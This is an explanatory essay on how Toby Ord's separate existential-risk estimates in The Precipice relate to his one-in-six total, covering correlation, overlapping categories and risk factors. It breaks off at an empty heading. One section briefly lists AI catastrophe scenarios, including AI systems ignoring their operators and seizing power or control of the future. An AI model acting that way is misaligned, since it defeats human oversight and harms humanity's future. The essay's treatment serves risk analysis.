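# How Toby Ord's Estimates of Separate Existential Risks Relate to His Total of One in Six

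## What the one-in-six figure measures

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He also gave a separate probability for each of about a dozen threats. Critics object that nobody can get the total by adding up the separate figures, because the threats share causes and some dangers may fall under two headings. They also point out that every figure is one person's judgment.

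Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, bases the argument of his book largely on history. For some 2,000 centuries humanity faced only natural dangers, and its long survival shows that the risk from them must be small. Nuclear weapons then gave people the power to destroy their own future, and Ord thinks that human wisdom has not kept up with that power. His best guess is that existential risk was around one in a hundred in the twentieth century. He puts it at one in six for this century and expects it to be higher in later ones unless humanity changes course. Risk this high cannot last, because at a constant one in six per century, the chance of getting through ten centuries is about 16 percent. Ord calls this period the Precipice and expects it to end within a few centuries, either because humanity reduces the risk or because it destroys itself.

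### The event behind the probability

In an interview published by the Future of Life Institute (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. He uses "potential" to mean the range of futures still open to humanity, and in particular how good the best realistically reachable ones are. Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential, since it leaves a single future in which humans make no choices. A collapse of civilization from which people could never recover would also destroy it, as would a dystopia in which humanity lives on under a political or economic system it can no longer escape.

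Even an enormous disaster doesn't count toward the one-in-six figure unless it permanently destroys humanity or civilization. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but European civilization did not collapse. Ord thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a 10 and a 50 percent chance of escalating to a nuclear war between the superpowers. Yet he puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at only one in 1,000, because he guesses that humanity would survive even a full-scale war.

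People often describe Ord's figure as the chance of extinction alone. When Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) introduced an interview with Ord on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (episode #72), they gave his figure as a one-in-six chance of humanity "being extinguished this century". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New infographic based on The Precipice*, described it as the chance of humanity not surviving the next century, and a commenter pointed out that Ord's estimates also cover permanent dystopia and permanent collapse. The distinction matters when comparing Ord's estimates with those of other forecasters. His probability of extinction alone must be lower than one in six, but readers can't calculate it from his table, which lists risks by cause rather than by outcome.

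Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. In the podcast he gave the example of an asteroid, where the catastrophe falls on the last day when people could still have launched a deflection mission or started to stockpile enough food. This rule matters most for climate change, because warming could pass a point of no return within the hundred years but have its worst effects in the centuries after. The one-in-six figure therefore includes some disasters that become unavoidable by 2120 but whose main effects come later.

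### Table 6.1

Ord collects his estimates in Table 6.1 of the book. The percentages in the right-hand column are conversions of his odds.

| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
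| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
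| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans, and unaligned artificial intelligence is AI whose goals do not match human interests. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, explained the vaguer categories. "Other environmental damage" covers overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Naturally arising pandemics count as anthropogenic because air travel, medicine and other changes in society have altered how diseases arise and spread, so humanity's long record of surviving them is a weaker guide to future risk than its record of surviving asteroids.

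The rows differ so much in size that most of them barely affect the total. Natural risk contributes only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is why the anthropogenic subtotal and the grand total are both one in six. AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows for unforeseen and other anthropogenic risks make up about 98 percent of the sum of the rows, and AI alone makes up a little over half. Multiplying Ord's figure for nuclear war by five would add less than half a percentage point to the total. The two catch-all rows together come to a risk of more than 5 percent, well above the figure for engineered pandemics, although neither describes a single mechanism that a reader could examine.

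### Conditions on the figures

Each of these numbers is a degree of belief, expressing how strongly Ord expects an event given what he knows. Most of the rows have no frequency to measure, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Ord acknowledges this, and also that the risks are too complex for simple mathematical analysis. He gives numbers anyway because readers could take a phrase like "a grave risk" to mean anything from 1 to 99 percent. He also writes that, while some people avoid numbers so that nobody can hold them to a claim, he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can see where he went wrong.

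In the podcast, Ord distinguished his own estimates from the scientific figures he reports elsewhere in the book. For example, astronomers put the chance of a strike by an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across at about one in 1.5 million in an average century. For the coming century the figure is roughly a hundred times lower, because they have plotted the paths of the known asteroids and found none on course for Earth. Ord's estimate in his table, one in a million, also covers comets, which are harder to detect, and accounts for whether people could deflect the object or survive the impact. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to confine such subjective estimates to the table, and that he did not expect the couple of pages he spends on a risk to compel readers to accept his number.

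The estimates are also rough. Ord writes in the caption to Table 6.1 that they represent the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means a range of about 3 to 30 percent. Aird thought this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject and would have allowed for errors of orders of magnitude, at least downwards, since a risk of one in ten cannot be a hundred times larger. A commenter on Aird's post suggested that the 3 might come from rounding. Rounding a probability to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes it by at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" mean nearly the same thing.

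That explanation fits the small estimates, which are all powers of ten. It fits the large ones less well, because one in 30 is about halfway between one in 10 and one in 100 on a logarithmic scale, and the difference between one in 30 and one in 50 is smaller than the error Ord allows on either. His margin of error is also wide compared with the differences at issue in most disputes about the arithmetic. If the AI estimate moved to the top of its range, it would add 20 percentage points, more than twice the combined contribution of all the other risks.

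Ord's figures are his estimates of what will in fact happen, including people's likely response to the risks. Forecasts of danger often assume business as usual instead, meaning that efforts to reduce the risks stay at their present level. In the podcast, Ord put the business-as-usual risk at about one in three, twice the published total. He explained the difference by comparing humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. Humanity will probably remove one before pulling the trigger, he said, and could remove both with a serious effort.

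He expects this response because the two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that are still maturing. He thinks near misses and obvious signs of the technologies' power will alert people to the danger if arguments haven't already. He wondered whether one in three should be the headline figure, since it shows how much risk there is to remove, but he held back because business as usual is hard to define. He said an ordinary probability is a best guess about whether something happens, whereas a probability that depends on certain trends continuing leaves it unclear which trends and at what level. He acknowledged that his choice also has a drawback, because the estimate has to take into account whether people follow the advice of the book that contains it.

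The one-in-six figure is therefore partly a forecast of how governments will respond. A reader who accepts everything Ord says about pandemics and AI, but expects a slower response than he does, could reach a figure closer to one in three.

The figures also apply to a specific period, the hundred years from 2020. Almost four years after publication, Ord returned in *The Precipice Revisited* to how the risks had changed, which he said was the question people asked him most.

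### What Ord says about the total

One source of the idea that one in six is the sum of the rows is the March 2020 podcast. Robert Wiblin, one of the two interviewers, read out most of Table 6.1, grouped the rest as "everything else" at one in 30 or one in 20, and said that adding these together gives one in six. He then asked Ord how far he would stand by that figure and how seriously people should take it.

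Ord neither confirmed nor corrected the addition. He first discussed the status of all the numbers in the table, then called the total his "best guess" at how likely humanity is to lose its potential before the end of the century. He went on to discuss the point of no return and business as usual, and again called the total a "best guess". He did not describe a calculation for it, although in the same interview he broke his AI figure down into the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity and the chance that they then lose control of the future.

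Ord uses similar wording in the book's first chapter, where he writes that "given everything I know", he puts the existential risk this century at around one in six. He refers the reader to Table 6.1 for a breakdown. This wording fits an overall judgment that he then divided among the table's rows at least as well as it fits a total he built up from them. It would also be strange if he had simply added the rows, because Chapter 6 explains mathematically how several risks combine into one. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a fault-finding exercise wrote about that chapter, praises this treatment as very solid.

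Ord's separate estimates add up to about 19 percent, which is closer to one in five than one in six. Wiblin's list adds up to about one in six (just under 17 percent) only with the lower of his two guesses for "everything else", one in 30. The rows he was summarizing in that category (unforeseen risks, other anthropogenic risks and other environmental damage) add up to about one in 18. Ord's total is two or three percentage points below the sum of his rows. This gap is small compared with the effect of changing the AI estimate by a factor of 3, and the total should be lower than the sum, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is lower than the sum of their separate chances whenever more than one of them could happen.

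If Ord did not reach his total by adding the separate risks, the complaint that he added correlated risks does not apply. His total and his separate estimates must still be consistent with each other, and whether they are depends on how strongly the risks are correlated.

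## How separate probabilities combine, and what correlation changes

For any two risks, the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the chance that both happen:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term subtracts the probability that both catastrophes happen, because adding the separate probabilities counts it twice. Correlation affects the total only by changing this joint probability.

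If one risk is 10 percent and another is 20 percent, then out of 100 equally likely futures, the first catastrophe happens in 10 and the second in 20. If the risks are mutually exclusive, no future has both catastrophes, and the total risk is 30 percent. If they are independent, the first catastrophe happens in a tenth of the 20 futures that have the second, so two futures have both and the total is 28 percent. The overlap is greatest when the risks are fully nested, meaning that the first catastrophe happens only in futures that also have the second. The total is then 20 percent, the same as for the second risk alone.

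The same three cases apply to any number of risks with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, including the rows of Table 6.1:

| Relationship between the risks | Total risk | Risks of 10% and 20% | Rows of Table 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ | 30% | 19.0% (1 in 5.3) |
| Independent | 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ) | 28% | 17.8% (1 in 5.6) |
| Fully nested | the largest of p₁ … pₙ | 20% | 10% (1 in 10) |

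The top and bottom cases are also the limits. However the risks are related, the total can't be lower than the largest single risk, because it includes that risk. It can't be higher than the sum of the risks, because overlap can only reduce the total.

### From the rows to one in six

Without the subtotals, Table 6.1 has eleven rows. In percentage points, and leaving out stellar explosions as too small to show, they add up as follows:

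10 + 3.33 + 3.33 + 2 + (3 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.01) + 0.0001 ≈ 18.99

If the risks are independent, the calculation starts from the chance of escaping each one. The chance of escaping all seven of the small risks is 0.9968, so the chance of escaping everything is:

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.9968 ≈ 0.82154

That leaves a total risk of 17.8 percent, or one in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. Any total between about 15.4 and 18.2 percent rounds to one in six, but the plain sum falls outside that range.

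Someone could therefore reach Ord's published total by treating the rows as independent and rounding the answer, or by assuming a mild positive correlation. Both methods are reconstructions, since Ord describes no calculation for the total.

The rows should be added if each gives the chance that its threat is the one that destroys humanity's potential. That potential can be lost only once, so no two of these events can both happen, and the total is 19.0 percent. The rows can overlap only if each gives the chance that a threat would destroy humanity's potential if nothing else had done so first. Ord probably has something like this second reading in mind, because he discusses how the risks are correlated. The choice of reading changes the total by only about one percentage point.

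### Ord's own view of correlation

In chapter 6, Ord writes that he would "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". This is plausible because a war between great powers could make several catastrophes more likely at once, and a competent international body could reduce the risk of several.

When the correlations are unknown, he also recommends first assuming that the risks are independent, then seeing how the answer changes if they are fully correlated or fully anti-correlated. For risks as small as these, full correlation is the nested case and full anti-correlation is the mutually exclusive case.

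*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of working notes by four critics of the chapter, questions whether anyone can estimate correlations between existential risks reliably and whether Ord's check is useful for setting priorities. Their published critique nonetheless praises his mathematics.

The check is useful at least for the total, because it gives a definite range without an estimate of any correlation. Ord's separate estimates imply a total between 10 and 19 percent. Assuming independence gives a total near the top of that range. From there, negative correlation could raise the total by only 1.1 percentage points, while positive correlation could in principle lower it by almost 8.

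If Ord's risks are correlated, as the objection holds, that mostly suggests his total is too high given the probabilities in his rows. Once each row includes every route to its catastrophe, positive correlation means that the catastrophes are concentrated in fewer futures, so more futures escape them all. People who stress that threats are connected usually mean that the world is more dangerous than a list of separate threats would suggest. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a presentation subtitled "Survival in a Complex Interconnected World", criticizes the habit of picking out the most important hazards and looking for tractable, neglected solutions to each. Connections can certainly add danger. If a climate disaster makes nuclear war more likely, an estimate of nuclear war that ignores the connection is too low. But that is an error in the row for nuclear war, not in how the rows are combined.

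### A worked example of a shared cause

To see how much a realistic correlation would matter, suppose that every risk depends on whether humanity responds in time, and that the chance of this is one half. Each risk falls to zero if humanity responds and doubles if it doesn't, with AI, for example, going to 20 percent and engineered pandemics to 6.7 percent. Each risk therefore keeps its original value on average. Suppose also that the risks are independent of each other given whether humanity responds.

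In the bad case, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is about 66.5 percent, so the total risk is 33.5 percent, close to Ord's one in three for business as usual. In the good case, the total risk is zero. The average of the two totals is 16.8 percent.

This is a strong correlation by any ordinary standard, since a single event decides whether there is any risk at all. Yet it moves the total by only about one percentage point, from 17.8 to 16.8. To get a much bigger change, the danger has to be packed into a much less likely bad case:

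| Chance of the bad case | Rows multiplied by | Total in the bad case | Total overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shared cause) | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 33.5% | 16.8% |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | 47.2% | 15.7% |
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 69.2% | 13.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 100% | 10.0% |

The first three totals in the right-hand column all round to one in six. The last row is the fully nested limit, where an AI catastrophe is certain in the bad case, so the other threats add nothing to the total. Few people would defend this view, because it requires a nine in ten chance that humanity faces no existential risk this century and a one in ten chance that it is doomed.

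The total changes so little because AI is by far the largest risk and the others are small. The total can't fall below AI's 10 percent, so correlation can only reduce the 9 points that the other risks add. Small probabilities also overlap very little. If the risks are independent, the chance of both an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic is 10 percent of 3.3 percent, or a third of a percentage point, and all the overlaps together take only 1.1 points off the sum. The shared cause in the example doubles the overlap between each pair of risks, which lowers the total by roughly another point.

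If the separate risks were larger, correlation would matter far more. Two independent risks of 50 percent give a total of 75 percent, but if they always occur together, the total is 50 percent.

Even with Ord's estimates, a shared cause matters substantially to anyone who can find out which case holds. In the example, a person who learns that humanity has failed to respond should raise their estimate of the total risk from 16.8 percent to 33.5 percent. The overall figure doesn't show this difference because it averages over both cases.

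### What it is worth to remove a risk

Correlation and overlap also affect how much the total would fall if one of the threats disappeared, which Ord discusses in Appendix D of the book. Removing a 10 percent risk lowers the total by 10 percentage points if the risks are mutually exclusive. If they are independent, the total falls by less the higher the other risks are, because a world that escapes one catastrophe may still suffer another.

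Independent risks of 10 percent and 90 percent make a total risk of 91 percent. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by one percentage point, to 90 percent, while removing the larger lowers it by 81 points, to 10 percent. The larger risk is nine times as probable, but removing it lowers the total 81 times as much. In general, removing an independent risk with probability p lowers the total by the overall chance of survival multiplied by the odds of that risk, p/(1−p). The odds grow only slightly faster than the probability when p is small, but much faster as p approaches one.

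Ord concludes that larger risks are disproportionately important, and more so the more the risks are correlated. His estimates are too low for the effect to be large. If the risks are independent, removing the risk from AI would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points, and removing the risk from engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8. The reduction from removing AI is thus 3.2 times as large, while Ord's estimate for AI is 3 times his estimate for engineered pandemics. In the shared-cause example, the ratio of the reductions rises to 3.5. It becomes extreme only under full nesting, because removing engineered pandemics would then not lower the total at all.

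Comparing threats by how much they add to the total also assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this as a reasonable approximation. A permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are incalculably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. The entry gives two exceptions. First, some catastrophes might create suffering on an astronomical scale, which would be worse than extinction. Second, as Ord notes, some risks are more likely in worlds with high potential. AI is the obvious example, because it could destroy humanity's potential but could also help to fulfil it, and the total counts only the risk.

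### How people divide money between risks

Most people don't seem to reason about combined risks in this way. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested how Americans would divide a hypothetical $100 million between projects against three independent disasters to minimize the chance that any of them happened. The study used three online samples with a total of 2,072 participants, each of whom got six of the 120 versions of the problem.

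The researchers gave each disaster two numbers, a starting chance of survival (s) and an addressability (a), which measures how much spending would improve that chance. They proved that the best way to divide the money depends only on the ratio of s to a. The first dollar should go to the disaster with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, further spending should keep the two equal.

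For example, suppose that spending the whole $100 million budget on disaster A would raise the chance of surviving it from 20 to 60 percent. The same money would raise the chance of surviving B from 40 to 90 percent, or C from 80 to 90 percent. The best plan is to spend $65 million on A, $35 million on B and nothing on C, which raises the chance of surviving all three from 6.4 to 21.2 percent. An even split raises it to only 15.7 percent. Spending everything on B, where the money adds the most percentage points, raises it to only 14.4 percent.

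Participants spread the money too evenly. Their allocations averaged 1.03 on a measure of spread (entropy) where a perfectly even three-way split scores 1.10, while the optimal allocations averaged 0.83. Participants also gave too little to the disasters that people were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule of thumb to the choices, with one weight for the starting chance of survival and another for addressability. Participants gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight that the optimal allocations required (2.39 against 2.98), but gave survival only about a quarter of the required weight (0.97 against 3.63).

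Rewording the problem didn't help. In a second experiment, one group saw the effects of spending as increases in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which spared them most of the arithmetic. Both groups divided the money much as the original participants had. Of those who saw the multiplying factors, 59 percent failed the check question, compared with about a third in the other conditions. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that nobody has to compare the projects one by one.

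They acknowledge that the participants were members of the public rather than policymakers, and that the problems assumed each extra dollar helps as much as the last, which is rarely true. For anyone using Ord's table, though, the main limitation is how dangerous the hypothetical worlds were, with starting chances of survival drawn from anywhere between 1 and 99 percent.

A commenter named Vasco raised this when Elga posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one of the paper's examples, three disasters had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which left less than one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. Vasco thought the real risks were far lower. He argued that when every risk is 10 percent or less, the gain from several small reductions is very nearly the sum of those reductions, so people can simply spend where a dollar removes the most risk.

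Elga largely agreed, and added that Ord makes the same point about small risks in Appendix D. To show the size of the effect, he compared a risk with a 90 percent chance of survival to one with a 99 percent chance. A small improvement in the first chance does 10 percent more for overall survival than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80 percent, the advantage grows to about 24 percent. By the same calculation, using Ord's figures, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point does about 7 percent more for overall survival than cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by one point.

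## Whether the categories overlap or count a danger twice

Adding or multiplying the rows of Table 6.1 makes sense only if each danger is counted in exactly one row. Two rows might, however, describe the same scenario. If a dictator uses AI to set up a permanent tyranny, a reader could file the result under AI or under dystopias. One catastrophe might also have several causes. If a war sets off a reckless race to build AI, and the AI then takes over, someone might count the disaster once for the war and again for the AI.

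### What belongs in the AI row

Michael Aird pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that Ord doesn't say precisely what he means by "unaligned AI". Aird listed five kinds of AI catastrophe that the estimate might include. Most of them could also fit somewhere else in Table 6.1:

| Kind of AI catastrophe | Other rows that could cover it |
|---|---|
| AI systems ignore what their operators want and pursue other goals, for example by seizing power | None |
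| AI systems try to do what their operators want but make a catastrophic mistake | Engineered pandemics, if the mistake releases a pathogen |
| AI systems obey operators who are malicious or hungry for power | Other anthropogenic risks (dystopia), or engineered pandemics |
| AI systems follow the values humanity thinks it has, and these turn out to be wrong | Other anthropogenic risks (dystopia) |
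| AI systems without goals of their own do harm as a side effect, for example by destabilizing nuclear strategy | Nuclear war |

Ord's book concentrates on an AI system seizing control of the future, the scenario he finds most plausible. But he also writes that the builders of a system may be trying to win wars or maximize profits rather than serve humanity. Later in the chapter he names two "other threats": people gradually handing power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones.

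Aird couldn't tell whether these threats are part of the one in ten. Ord might mean that all five kinds together come to one in ten. He might mean that some of them add up to one in ten and the rest are negligible, although a risk would have to be very low to count as negligible in a table with a row for one in a billion. Or he might have left out some AI risks that are not negligible. Aird tentatively thought that at least the first four kinds matter, and that none of them outweighs the other three combined. If Ord's estimate covers only some of them, Aird would have reason to worry more than the estimate suggests.

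Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10 percent is the chance that "we lost control of the future in a negative way". He wasn't claiming that AI would cause extinction, and he would still call it an existential catastrophe if an AI system kept humans alive because it found them interesting. A dystopia run by AI therefore belongs in the AI row, and the slow slide probably does too. A dystopia run by people with obedient AI fits better under "other anthropogenic risks", because humans are still in charge. This boundary is workable, but Ord never states it as a rule.

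A badly drawn boundary between the AI row and the row for other anthropogenic risks could inflate the total only slightly. The second row is 2 percent, and dystopias are one of the five dangers in it. Even if the AI row already covered all five, removing the duplicate would lower the total from 17.8 to 16.2 percent, assuming independence, which is still about one in six.

Leaving a danger out could matter more than counting one twice. If misuse and the other AI threats outside the row came to 5 percent, the total would rise to about 22 percent, or one in 4.6. A duplicate can't be bigger than the row that contains it, but the table puts no limit on what might be missing.

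### What "unforeseen" can contain

The AI threats in question can't fall under unforeseen anthropogenic risks, which Ord puts at one in 30, because he named them in the book.

The category for unforeseen risks also shouldn't include unknown ways for a familiar threat to do damage, because Ord already allows for those in his estimate for that threat. He told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists had nuclear weapons from 1945 but didn't think of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, until the early 1980s. Climate change could have a similarly unforeseen effect. His estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change comes mainly from this possibility, since he knows of no way that warming would permanently end civilization. His worry about nuclear war is also largely about effects that nobody has modelled.

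The remaining row covers threats that are new in themselves, such as a weapon based on undiscovered physics. This row can overlap with the AI row too. If an advanced AI system invented the weapon and people used it, the disaster could count as unforeseen or as an AI catastrophe. A reader who thinks most new technology this century will come from AI has reason to suspect a large overlap. If both catch-all rows entirely duplicated the AI row, the total would fall to about 13 percent.

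Others besides Ord have used a large catch-all category. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, tried to list everything that might lead to an existential catastrophe and then estimated the chance that they had missed something. One of them said this was among their highest probabilities, despite the effort put into the list.

### The chance of striking first and the chance of striking alone

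Even if the boundaries between categories were perfect, it would still be unclear which of the two readings of a row Ord intends. Statisticians who study causes of death call the same two quantities crude and net probabilities. The crude probability of dying of cancer by age 80 is the chance that cancer kills the person by then, while the net probability is the chance that it would if nothing else could kill them.

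People die only once, so deaths from different causes are mutually exclusive, and their crude probabilities add up to the chance of dying. Net probabilities usually add up to more than that, because someone who dies of a heart attack at 70 might otherwise have died of cancer at 75. To combine net probabilities, a statistician has to assume something about whether people prone to heart attacks are also prone to cancer.

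In these terms, adding up the rows of Table 6.1 treats them as crude probabilities, and the calculation that assumes independence treats them as net ones. Ord's wording gives some support to both readings, but the net reading fits better overall. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the list of threats was one way of "cutting up the total amount of risk", which supports the crude reading because parts of a total can't overlap. But his remarks on correlation support the net reading, and so does his account of the asteroid estimate, which allows for deflection and survival but not for another catastrophe happening first.

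Reading Ord's figures as net probabilities, rather than as the chance that each catastrophe comes first, makes little difference to any single estimate. If they are net probabilities, and the risks are independent and spread over the century in the same way, the chance that a catastrophe from AI comes first is 9.6 percent rather than 10. For engineered pandemics, it is 3.1 percent rather than 3.3.

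The distinction matters more for what anyone could learn about correlation. In 1975 the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that nobody can determine how causes depend on one another from records of which cause occurred first and when, because a model with independent causes can fit the same records equally well, whatever the true dependence is.

To see why, imagine watching 1,000 copies of the Earth for a century. AI destroys 100 of them, engineered pandemics destroy 33, and 867 survive. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the 100 without AI, so these results are consistent with different net probabilities for pandemics. The net probability is 3.3 percent if none of the 100 would have had a pandemic catastrophe, 13.3 percent if all of them would have, and about 3.5 percent if the two risks are independent.

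The total is also the same, at 133 in 1,000, but the value of prevention changes. Making AI perfectly safe would save all 100 worlds otherwise lost to AI if none of them would have gone on to suffer a pandemic catastrophe, but it would save none if all of them would have.

Ord has much less evidence than this imaginary observer, because he can observe only one Earth and has no record of any existential catastrophe. He has to base his belief that the risks are positively correlated on reasoning about their causes, and a longer record of first events would not show whether he is right.

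### Causes that cut across the rows

Ord uses a separate method, borrowed from research on the global burden of disease, for causes that several catastrophes share. Researchers in that field divide deaths among diseases such as cancer and heart disease, but they also ask how many deaths there would be if nobody smoked. Smoking accounts for some of the deaths already counted under those diseases, so it isn't added to the list as another disease.

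In the same way, Ord asks how much the total risk would fall without a given risk factor, such as war between great powers. He guessed in the podcast that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of the total risk, or roughly one in 60, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

The one in 60 risk from great-power war is about 1.7 percentage points, while the row for nuclear war is only 0.1. Most of the danger from great-power war must therefore be included in other rows, presumably mainly those for AI and engineered pandemics. Anyone who added the 1.7 points to the rows would count those catastrophes twice.

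Risk factors can't be added to each other either. Suppose that in one future out of 100, humanity loses control of AI, but only because a war and a breakdown of AI regulation happen together. Preventing either one would remove the whole percentage point of risk, so each factor contributes one point, but preventing both would also remove only one. Ord made the same observation to Wiblin and colleagues, saying that once someone has pressed one button, the next may have less effect than its label states.

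Climate change has its own row in Ord's table, at 0.1 percent, and is also a risk factor that he guessed contributes between 0.1 and 1 percent. He was thinking mostly of the strain on governments and international relations, which would leave less capacity for other problems. He suggested that even a middling amount of warming might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by a tenth. By his figures, removing that strain would lower those two risks by about 1.2 percentage points in total, slightly more than the 1 percent at the top of his range.

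Ord later confirmed in an online exchange that his estimates for threats such as nuclear war do not include their role as risk factors. His estimate for nuclear war therefore excludes, for example, the risk added when the threat of war hinders efforts to control AI. That risk belongs in the AI estimate, and the total includes it as long as Ord assumed a realistically dangerous world when he estimated the risk from AI. If he assumed a calmer world, his AI estimate is too low.

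### Double catastrophes and cascades

Some researchers think counting risks this way misses the main danger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett have argued for an integrated assessment of catastrophic risks, since the risks interact and one policy can affect several of them. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential outcomes may come from interacting social and natural processes, many of which would not look like global catastrophic risks on their own. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses how a certain type of complexity could make civilization so fragile that the fragility is itself a source of existential risk.

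Ord replies that if two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both happening is only one in 10,000. The combination poses a sizeable risk only if the disasters are strongly correlated or one makes the other much more likely.

He tried some numbers for climate change. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make some other catastrophe ten times as likely. If the other catastrophe is a natural pandemic, with a risk of one in 10,000, the warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, concluded that a risk factor matters most when it acts on a risk that is already large. If the warming merely doubled the risk from engineered pandemics, it would add about 0.17 percentage points, nearly 40 times as much.

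This reply works well against pairs of rare disasters but less well against combinations of common ones. *Compound existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, notes that the events that combine need not be existential risks themselves. Two independent disasters that each have a one in five chance per century have a one in 25 chance of both happening in the same century. Multiplying their probabilities doesn't show how often such a combination would destroy humanity's potential for good.

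Ord conceded that he could be wrong. He said others had made little attempt at such calculations and hadn't really challenged his, and he invited people to put together "the scariest looking cases" of interacting risks.

In his 2022 talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Gideon Futerman distinguishes the hazard that strikes from the vulnerability that makes it deadly, much as a peanut is dangerous only to someone with an allergy. On this view, climate change could do most of its damage by weakening food, water and economic systems together until a modest shock makes them all collapse.

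His most specific case involves solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If another catastrophe stopped the program, the hidden warming would return quickly, so one disaster would directly cause a second. This is the kind of correlation that Ord's argument requires. But when Futerman considered nuclear war as the other catastrophe, he found that the geoengineering would probably make the war's effects slightly milder, because soot would cool the planet just as the warming returned.

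Ord replied in a comment on the talk that he welcomed both approaches, but preferred to start with a simple model and add complexity only to fix a glaring fault. He was happy to wait for important results from the more complex models. Haydn Belfield offered one straight away, from research on how island nations would cope with global disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and it has closed its only oil refinery. This finding is useful to New Zealand's government, but it doesn't give a probability of existential catastrophe.

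John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate risk, objected to Futerman's reasoning that if climate change could set off a global collapse through many small effects, so could antimicrobial resistance, bad monetary policy and the mispricing of water. The total risk would then be enormous, he argued, and the poorer, less resilient world of the 1920s should have collapsed. Futerman replied that a 5 percent chance per century could easily have gone unnoticed, since the highly globalized economy is less than a century old. This answers the point about history but doesn't give a mechanism, and Halstead went on to ask for an example of a cascade that would end in catastrophe.

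Cascades do happen. *Systemic Cascading Risks*, a 2022 essay, describes how the pandemic and rising food prices helped push Sri Lanka into default, after which protesters drove out its president. The essay also sketches routes to existential risk. For instance, mistrust between the United States and China could block agreements on AI, and a country losing a war might give its autonomous weapons more freedom. The essay presents these pathways as plausible but makes no strong claims about how likely they are. They also involve AI and weapons, which already have rows in Table 6.1.

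A collapse that built up from many ordinary failures, with no main cause, would be harder to assign to a category. Only the row for unforeseen risks could easily include it, and Futerman took that row as a sign that Ord accepts how unpredictable the danger is.

Futerman and Ord also disagree partly because they define existential catastrophe differently. Futerman counts the collapse of civilization even if people might later recover, whereas Ord counts it only if recovery is impossible. In another comment on the talk, Ord put the chance of a deep collapse from climate change at around 1 percent. This is ten times his figure for existential catastrophe from climate change in Table 6.1, because he expects humanity would eventually recover from most such collapses.

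Futerman guessed, with little confidence, that climate change adds from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to existential risk, and that the total risk is between 0.01 and 10 percent. He gives interactions between risks far more weight than Ord does, yet even his highest figure for the total is well below Ord's one in six.

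## Where the individual estimates come from

Most of Ord's one in six comes from the estimates with the least evidence behind them. Human history gives a firm limit on how high natural risk could be, but the estimates that make up nearly all of the total depend on arguments, expert opinion and Ord's own judgment.

### The evidence behind the rows

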